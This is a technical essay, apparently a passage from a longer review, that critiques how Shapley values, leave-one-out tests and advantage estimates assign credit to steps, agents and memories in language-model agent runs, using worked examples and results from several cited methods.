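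Shah tested this on a synthetic three-step model in which the run fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The credit here is blame for a failure, and steps outside the group are redrawn from the policy instead of deleted. The total to divide is the observed failure minus the chance of failing when the policy redraws everything. Shah gives this as 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. The chance of failure is then

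- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the policy redraws both steps
- 0.3 if it redraws one and the other stays wrong
- 1 if both stay wrong

Each of the two steps should get ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455. Shah's estimates, from randomly sampled orders, were 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for the third step and a total of 0.909. Redrawing one step while the other stays wrong would give each an effect of 0.7, or 1.4 in total, which is more than the 0.91 to be divided. The test, which involved no language model, confirms that the estimator works on a model with a known answer.

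### Tests on agents, memories and instructions

Most experiments with language models have divided credit among units larger than the steps of a run. Jiang and colleagues divided it among agents. Three agents worked independently on parts of 50 medical questions from the benchmark HealthBench, and the researchers pooled their answers and graded every subset of agents to get exact Shapley values. Leave-one-out effects had a rank correlation of 0.575 with these values and an error of 15.08 points.

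When Jiang and colleagues gave every agent an identical clone, the correlation fell to 0 and the error rose to 21.18. The figures for every other method are the same with and without clones, so they seem to have calculated this result instead of rerunning the agents. The result also follows from the definition, since removing one of two identical agents never changes the score.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' ordinary questions, the three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out effects of 0, 8 and 0. These are exactly the numbers we would expect if the first two agents had both covered the same 6 points and the second had covered another 8 alone, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as a failure without redundancy. Partial overlap like this is probably common among agents, and leave-one-out effects give neither agent credit for the shared points.

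Jiang and colleagues also propose a method that avoids reruns. A language model reads one run, traces which statements supported which, and uses that map to work out which sets of agents would have been enough. This took one-seventh of the model calls and reached a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact values. But one of its typical errors was overlooking duplicates. In one case, two agents each identified a patient's ulcers as a likely case of cutaneous leishmaniasis, and the method credited only the first, an error of 7 points on that one grading criterion.

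Yang and colleagues applied the Shapley value to an agent's stored memories, some of which can be outdated or misleading. They prove that leave-one-out testing cannot find two harmful memories that do the same damage. Suppose the score drops by Δ if either memory is present, and by no more if both are. Removing just one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out testing gives each an effect of 0. When memories are added in random order, each of the two comes before the other half the time and then causes the whole drop, so each gets a Shapley value of −Δ/2.

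In tests on ten collections of long dialogues, the method found 85.9% of the planted harmful memories. Hiding the memories it selected restored performance on 82.3% of tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than hiding those selected by their leave-one-out effects. The size of this advantage presumably depends on how many of the planted memories duplicated one another.

*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied written instructions that tell an agent how to do a task. The researchers split three sets of instructions into 9, 10 and 11 blocks and ran an agent with every possible subset of blocks, from 512 to 2,048 per set, on three test cases each. Leave-one-out effects produced many ties, while Shapley values separated the blocks more clearly. Removing blocks in order of their Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing them by leave-one-out effect or at random.

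This last result is weaker than it looks, because Liu and colleagues reused the results from which they had calculated the Shapley values. They measured the success rate after a removal as the average over all the subsets that lack the removed blocks. The average over all subsets lies midway between the average with a block and the average without it, so the first drop in the curve is exactly half the removed block's Banzhaf value. A ranking similar to Banzhaf's will therefore start with a steep drop by construction. New test cases would have provided an independent check.

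### Dividing the reward during training

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values as training rewards. The method compares a finished run's return (its total reward), Y, with the return Y′ that a baseline policy would have earned by choosing every action. Each action then gets a Shapley share of Y − Y′.

To find the value of a group, the method replays the run with the baseline policy choosing the group's actions. The other actions stay as recorded as long as the agent is in the same state as in the original run. If the state has changed, the agent chooses again. The replay also reuses the environment's recorded responses wherever both state and action match, so luck that affects both runs cancels out.

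They prove that training on these shares leaves the best policies unchanged. The shares add up to Y − Y′, so a policy's average total credit is its average return minus the baseline's. If the baseline is fixed, the same amount is subtracted for every policy, so the policy with the highest average return also has the highest average total credit.

In the experiments, however, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. The two average returns are then equal, so the average total credit is 0 for every policy. The proof still works if we hold the baseline fixed while calculating how to change the policy, but not if the baseline changes with the policy. The proof also uses only the total credit, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Shapley shares over any other division. Giving all of Y − Y′ to the last action, for example, would also leave the best policies unchanged.

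Li and colleagues also claim that every action that caused the return gets some credit. In their proof, they note that at least one term in the Shapley sum is not zero, but they overlook that positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose an agent runs two commands that each flip the same setting, and the task succeeds only if the setting ends up flipped. Either command alone would have worked, but together they undo each other and the run fails. Each command contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, so both get 0 credit. Leave-one-out testing does better here because removing either command makes the run succeed, so each has an effect of −1.

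The experiments used small artificial environments without language models. In one, the agent took 100 actions, of which only the first and sometimes the last mattered. Several older methods matched or beat the Shapley method when the rewards had no random noise. With noise, the Shapley method outperformed all of them, as expected if giving both runs the same luck helps.

Testing steps in groups still requires choosing a baseline to replace them, and that choice can greatly change how credit is shared within the same run. In another environment, an agent took 13 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was random actions, nearly all 13 steps got similar credit. When the baseline could navigate but ignored walls, the steps after the door got about 0, and the credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the baseline would have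 got wrong.

### Cases that group outcomes cannot separate

In the late preemption case, where the agent sends both lookups at once and the config file's answer arrives first, only the config lookup supplies the port. But every group has the same outcome as in version A, so each lookup again gets 1/2. Any other formula that uses only group outcomes, including Banzhaf's, must also give the same credit in both cases. Distinguishing the cases requires other information, such as which answer arrived first.

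Version B has a different problem. The unused backup, querying the documentation, is not a step in the run, so no group can include or exclude it. With the config read and the write step as players, the write step alone succeeds 90% of the time because the agent recovers. The config read gets

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05

which is even less than its leave-one-out effect of 0.1. The tester could instead add the agent's readiness to query the documentation as a player that can be switched off. If the write step is always present, the config read then gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55 and the readiness gets 0.45. As with the formal definitions, much depends on whether the model includes the backup.

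A positive share doesn't show whether a step is redundant either. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this point about collections of AI models. If two models respond identically to everything and either alone earns the full score, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, but an operator could delete either one without loss. The paper's own measure is the part of a model's behavior that no mixture of the other models can reproduce, and it is 0 for both. In a simulation with a strong model, its clone and a specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, although only the specialist did something the others could not.

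The same ambiguity affects steps. Two interchangeable lookups get 1/2 each, and so do two steps that are both necessary. Someone shortening the run could delete one of the lookups but neither of the necessary steps, and the shares alone don't distinguish the two cases. The leave-one-out effects do, because they are 0 and 0 for the lookups and 1 and 1 for the necessary steps. For this purpose, it makes sense to report both measures, or the interaction between the two steps.

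### What happens when many steps are missing

The Shapley value gives the same total weight to each group size. In a run of 20 steps, the comparison that removes only the step being credited gets 1/20 of the weight. Half of the weight goes to groups that lack more than half of the other steps. Deleting that many steps usually leaves a history the agent would never create, and the outcome may then reflect the agent's confusion more than the loss of the steps.

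Redrawing the absent steps from the policy, as Shah does, avoids gaps in the history, but the steps that stay may no longer fit the redrawn ones. If the policy replaces both lookups and the write step stays word for word, the write step is enough by itself and the lookups get no credit, as in a pinned continuation.

Li and colleagues' rule avoids this by letting the agent choose again whenever its state has changed. That works in small environments, where an agent can soon return to a state it was in before. But a language-model agent's state includes its whole message history, so changing one step changes every later state. The agent then chooses all the later steps again, including those that were supposed to stay the same. The outcome depends mainly on the earliest replaced step, so testing a group hardly differs from replacing that one step and letting the agent continue from there.

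Redrawing also changes the total credit to be divided. Suppose redrawing either lookup in version A produces another useful lookup 80% of the time. Redrawing both then leaves the agent without the port in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of runs, so the total credit is 0.04 instead of 1, and each lookup gets 0.02. This credit reasonably measures how much the two choices improved on the agent's usual behavior, but it barely reflects how much the agent needed a lookup.

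### The number of groups

A run of n steps has 2ⁿ groups, which is more than a million for 20 steps, so testers sample random orders. Yang and colleagues give a bound on the error: with n players and L sampled orders, the chance that any estimated share is off by ε or more is at most

2n × exp(−L × ε² / 2)

By this bound, a run of 64 steps needs about 1,570 orders, or roughly 100,000 groups, for a 95% chance that every estimated share is within 0.1 of its true value. An error of 0.1 is still too large, since 64 equal shares of a success would be about 0.016 each. The bound assumes the worst case, so real runs may need fewer samples.

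Liu and colleagues test only 3n² groups, which would be 12,288 for 64 steps, and choose them where earlier results varied most. They accept some bias in return. Their method also assumes a fixed list of players, and they warn that it fits tasks of varying length poorly. This is a problem for agents, whose runs vary in length.

Long chains in which every step matters are particularly hard to sample. In one of Li and colleagues' environments, the agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row. Their method did better than the older methods on the longer chains, but it got worse as the chains grew. Replacing a random group of actions almost always broke the chain, so most groups returned nothing and gave no information about individual steps.

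A tester can reduce the number of players by combining consecutive steps into phases, such as finding the fault, editing the code and running the tests. Eight phases form only 256 possible groups. Testing these groups gives each phase a share of the credit, which the tester still has to divide among its steps.

### Are equal shares a finding?

The equal shares in version A come from the requirement that steps with the same effect on every group receive the same credit. Other divisions also add up to the full outcome. For example, we could add the steps in the order they happened and credit each with the change it makes. The config read would then get 1 and the documentation query 0, because the agent already had the port when it made the query.

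A defender of the Shapley value can reply that equal shares are a convention for dividing a reward fairly, not a claim about which step acted. You describes the purpose of Shapley values in much the same way. On this view, giving each lookup 1/2 in the late preemption case is not a mistake, because the lookups were interchangeable with respect to success and the outcomes give no reason to credit one more than the other.

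This reply is fair if the aim is to divide a reward, but it means a share of 1/2 is not evidence that the agent used the documentation's answer.

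## Does training need the actual cause, or only the average difference?

Training may not require knowing whose answer the agent used. An action's advantage is enough to determine whether training should make that action more or less likely. The advantage is how much better the expected result is after this action than after the policy's usual choice. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) interprets it as the causal effect of an action on the expected return. It averages over what might follow the action rather than describing what happened in one run. On this view, a score near zero is correct for a replaceable step.

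The opposing position is that the actual cause matters because of how people use the scores. They may use the label "redundant" to penalize long runs, prune an agent's history, or audit why the agent acted as it did. Giving that label to the step that actually produced the result can do damage in all three cases.

### Why a small advantage can be enough

In version B of the port-number example, the policy reads the config file with probability p = 0.8 and then always succeeds. Otherwise it recovers 90% of the time. Its success rate is therefore

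p + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1 × p

so each percentage point added to p adds 0.1 points of success. The config read's advantage is the 0.02 that a fresh draw from the policy gave earlier, and the uninformative first step has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.98 = −0.08.

A policy-gradient update multiplies each advantage by the rate of change of the action's log-probability. With respect to p, this is 1/p for the config read and −1/(1 − p) for the alternative. Weighted by how often each action occurs, the average update is

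0.8 × (1/0.8) × 0.02 + 0.2 × (−1/0.2) × (−0.08) = 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10

This is exactly the slope of the success rate. If the policy read the file 99% of the time, the advantages would be 0.001 and −0.099, and the average update would still be 0.10. So the config read's small score doesn't mislead training.

Credit for supplying the port could mislead training. Suppose the agent always recovers from an uninformative first step, so its success rate is 1 however often it reads the config file first. The config read would still get a credit of 1 for supplying the port, while the uninformative step would get 0 because a later query supplied it. Training on these credits would push the agent toward the config file even if that route were slower.

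### Credit from sampled alternatives

*The Trace Is the State* uses the advantage in a training method for teams of agents, called C3. The method restores the message history to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives from the current policy, and lets the team finish from each one. If every alternative gets the same number of continuations,

credit of a message = average score after it − average score after the other alternatives

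In the main experiment, a Reasoner wrote two plans for each math problem, and an Actor wrote four solutions using each plan. Suppose three of the four solutions using plan 1 are correct, but only one of the four using plan 2 is. Plan 1 gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and plan 2 gets −0.5. The same eight solutions are used to calculate the Actor's credit. Under plan 1, each correct solution gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

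Including a message in the average it is compared with shrinks its credit. If we compared plan 1 with the average of both plans, it would get only 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. When the message is left out, its credit on average equals its advantage, provided the recorded history contains everything that affects what happens next. The comparison also avoids the offset that a blank message adds, because all the alternatives come from the policy.

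The credit is still noisy. With n alternatives, c continuations of each, and scores that vary by σ² after a given alternative, the variance of one credit is

σ² × n / (c × (n − 1))

For two plans with four continuations each and a success rate near 50%, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.25 × 2/4 = 0.125, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.35. In a separate test with four plans per problem and four continuations per plan, C3's ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking from 16 fresh continuations. Two independent rankings from 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, and a neural network trained to predict the scores reached only 0.29.

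A step can matter even when no version of it has much advantage over the others. In a chain of ten agents, the first agent only restated the problem. The true values of its possible messages had a variance of 0.003, compared with 0.077 for the plans in the two-agent team, and the rankings of its messages from two halves of the data were almost uncorrelated (0.01). One restatement was about as good as another, so there was little for training to improve. These figures don't measure whether the team could do without a restatement.

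A two-agent team solved 82.8% of MATH500 problems after training with C3, compared with 74.5% after training with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. The team used the small model Qwen3-4B, with a limit of 512 tokens per message. The difference was 8.28 points over five training runs per method, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.48 to 9.08. The differences on three other math benchmarks were small enough to be chance.

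With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team solved 88.5% of MATH500 before this training and 89.5% after training with C3. With MAGRPO, it reached 89.0% before training became unstable. Much of the 8.28-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. The experiments support giving each message its own credit instead of sharing one score, but they don't compare credit based on average differences with credit based on actual causes.

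### One lookup too many, or two

In version A, the agent reads the config file and also queries the documentation. Suppose training can change how often it does each. Let a be the probability that it reads the config file, b the independent probability that it queries the documentation, and c the cost of one lookup. The success rate is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so

expected score = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) − c × (a + b)

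Reading the config helps only when the agent doesn't query the documentation, so it is worth 1 − b − c, where b is the probability of the query and c is the penalty for each step. Likewise, the documentation query is worth 1 − a − c, where a is the probability of reading the config. If the agent always does both and the penalty is 0.05, each step is worth −0.05, and training should make both less common.

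But the values change as the policy changes. If b falls to 0.9, the config read is worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05, so training makes it more common again. Once the agent always reads the config file, the documentation query is worth −0.05 and becomes rarer. The agent ends up with one lookup and a score of 0.95. If a and b fall at exactly the same rate, both probabilities stop at 0.95, where each lookup is worth 0. Any small difference between them then grows until only one lookup is left.

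Labels that someone assigns once don't correct themselves in this way:

| Procedure | Lookups left | Success rate | Score if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Test one, remove it, then test the other | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Test each in the full run, then remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both "redundant" labels in the last row were correct when the tester assigned them, because the agent could lose either lookup as long as it kept the other.

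Training can make the same mistake if it changes the agents' choices too much between measurements. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Together they earn 0 if both choose 0, 2 if exactly one chooses 1, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7. For either agent, choosing 1 earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 on average, while choosing 0 earns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If both switch to 1, their average reward falls from 0.75 to −1.

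One remedy is to update the agents in turn and measure each one's advantage after the changes already made to the others. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that an idealized version of this procedure never lowers the joint return. The proof splits a joint advantage into a sum, in which each term takes the earlier choices into account. We can split the change in success from removing both lookups in the same way:

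removing both = removing the config read + removing the documentation query once the config read is gone = 0 + (−1) = −1

Even removing one lookup at a time can go wrong if conditions change after training. Suppose each source is independently unavailable 10% of the time. A second lookup then raises the success rate from 0.9 to 0.99, for a net gain of 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, so the agent should keep it. An agent trained where neither source ever fails would learn to drop the second lookup, even though it might need that backup in use.

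### Labels that decide what an agent remembers

*AGORA* (2026) trains a scoring model on 21,523 removal labels to shorten an agent's history. Each label measures how much one past step matters for the current decision. The method samples the agent's next action four times with the full history and four times without that step, and the label is the share of the four pairs in which the actions differ.

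When the agent runs, the method always keeps the instructions, the current observation, the last two steps and any step that scores above 0.9. It then adds the highest-scoring older steps, up to a budget of a quarter of the history's length. If two older steps both contain the port number, removing either may leave the next action unchanged, so both would get low labels. Both could then drop out of the history if other steps fill the budget. Because the scorer learns from labels based on single removals, it has no direct way to learn to keep one of the two.

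An audit may need the actual source rather than the average difference. If someone has tampered with the config file, an investigator wants to know which runs took their port number from it. A low advantage or a "redundant" label could lead the investigator to overlook the step that read the file.

### How one training method labels steps

Wen and colleagues' *TrajEvolve* method uses removal labels in both a penalty and a tool that shortens runs. It applies its deletion test to each step of a successful run, from first to last. When it finds a step redundant, it keeps that step and the later actions that depend on it deleted in every later test. It labels a step "necessary" if the task fails when that step is deleted along with those already removed.

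The running set prevents the double deletion in version A. Suppose an agent creates a folder and later runs a command that creates the same folder only if it is missing. When the method removes the first command, the second creates the folder and the task succeeds, so the method labels the first "redundant". It then tests the second command with the first still removed. The task fails because there is no folder, so the method labels the second command "necessary".

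Testing in the opposite order would swap the labels. In the original run, the first command created the folder and the second did nothing, yet the method labels the first as redundant. This is harmless for shortening the run, because either command is enough, but someone who used the labels to find out which command created the folder would get the wrong answer.

Order also matters in the example of the cabinet and the bathroom, where testing the steps from first to last gives the right answer. If the method tests the trip to the bathroom first, removing it leaves the agent at the cabinet, so the walk back is unnecessary too. If the method tested the walk back first, it would label that step "necessary".

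No order of removal helps if an agent flips a setting and later flips it back. Removing either command alone leaves the setting wrong, so both are labeled "necessary", although the agent needed neither. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that failure after a removal doesn't prove a step was necessary, but their procedure still assigns the label.

Their description of the computation required also conflicts with the running set. They say the replays are independent and can all run in parallel. This is true for different runs, but within one run each test depends on the results of the earlier ones. Testing every step at once, without the running set, would label both folder commands redundant.

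The method counts information-gathering steps as necessary by default, so training on its labels could not teach the agent in version A to drop both lookups, but it would not discourage the extra one either. However, the method classifies steps by type of action, and it counts some searches as changes to the environment.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. It goes to a drawer and opens it, does the same with a second, then finds the knife on a countertop. The method tests these four steps because moving and opening change the environment, and it labels all four redundant. They made no difference in this run, but the agent had no information about where the knife was, and in another run the knife could be in a drawer. An unsuccessful search, like a check that passes, can be worth making on average.

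### What a label does to training

The penalty is a weight multiplied by the share of redundant steps, which is 0.4 in the knife run. Wen and colleagues compare eight runs of the same task by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If all eight runs succeed and only the knife run has redundant steps, its score is about −2.5 however small the weight, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

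That score applies to every step of the run. The six necessary steps get a bonus of 0.5, which still leaves them at about −2. Mistaken labels could therefore have a large effect late in training, when most runs succeed and differ only in how many steps the method labels redundant.

The method also deletes redundant steps from old runs, replays the shortened runs, and trains the agent on those that succeed. Wen and colleagues argue that ordinary training removes redundant steps too slowly. If an agent has a 20% chance of taking a redundant action at each of 25 points in a run, only about 0.4% of its runs (0.8²⁵) will contain no redundant actions. If they are right, the average difference may be the correct target but take too long to learn from sampled runs.

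The proof assumes that redundancy falls only when a group contains at least one run with no redundant steps. But the penalty gives a run with two redundant steps a higher reward than an equally long run with five. That difference could train the agent to take fewer redundant steps even when every run in the group has some, so the proof probably overstates the problem.

### Better scores, uncertain labels

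Wen and colleagues compared their method with GiGPO, which assigns step credit by comparing actions that different runs took from the same state. They trained two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 and averaged the success rates over three random seeds:

| Environment and model size | GiGPO | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks), 1.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 88.3% | 95.3% |
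| WebShop (online shopping), 1.5 billion | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.8% | 82.0% |

Successful runs were also shorter, averaging 7.91 steps against 8.76 on ALFWorld and 5.15 against 5.33 on WebShop. On ScienceWorld, where much of the work is gathering information, the new method reached 95.3% on familiar kinds of task, while GiGPO reached 93.0%.

The method as a whole performs well, but the labels may not explain most of the gain. Removing the part that edits old runs lowered performance more than removing the step credit did. Besides deleting steps, that part corrects badly formatted actions and lets the agent try again from its first error. It also trains only on edited runs that succeed when replayed, which filters out deletions that break the task. The agent could therefore improve even if many labels were wrong. Some of the gain might also come from extra computation,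 because each training step took about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO, a simpler method that gives every step in a run the same credit.

The shorter runs don't settle the question either, because a plain length penalty might also shorten them. Training with shuffled labels would show how much it matters which steps are penalized.

Wen and colleagues check the labels only indirectly, in an appendix. They trained a small model to predict which steps are redundant, mainly for use on failed runs, where the removal test doesn't work. On successful runs, its predictions matched the labels from replay 95.1% of the time on ALFWorld and 87.6% on WebShop. This shows that the model learned to imitate the labels, including any that depend on the order of testing. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many steps were redundant, because if 90% were necessary, a model that always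 answered "necessary" would be right 90% of the time.

On failed runs, they compared the predictions with the judgments of another language model, GPT-5.2, and found agreement of 85.0% and 77.3%, figures they describe as approximate. GPT-5.2 read the runs without changing any steps, so its judgments aren't a causal test.

The edited runs, which the current policy did not produce, also need checking. In the shortened knife run, the agent goes straight to the countertop. The model must then write a reason for each action in the edited run, so it has to justify going to the countertop before it has seen the knife there. This may teach it to look first in a sensible place, or to make lucky guesses sound reasonable.

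Wen and colleagues report that training on edited runs changed the policy only slightly, with an average KL divergence of 0.0054 on ALFWorld and 0.0075 on WebShop. Only about 1% of tokens changed in probability by more than the training method allows. But they measured each change from the policy's probabilities just before the update, so even an action the policy would almost never take counts as a small change if the update raises its probability only a little. These results show that training was stable, but they don't show that the edited runs were natural or that their labels were correct.

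*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) audits step-level credit on ALFWorld by replaying runs, and it warns against overinterpreting per-step scores. *The Trace Is the State* takes from that audit the related point that comparing a credit method with its own estimates shows only that the method agrees with itself. A more informative test of Wen and colleagues' labels would be to label the same successful runs in several orders and count how many labels change.
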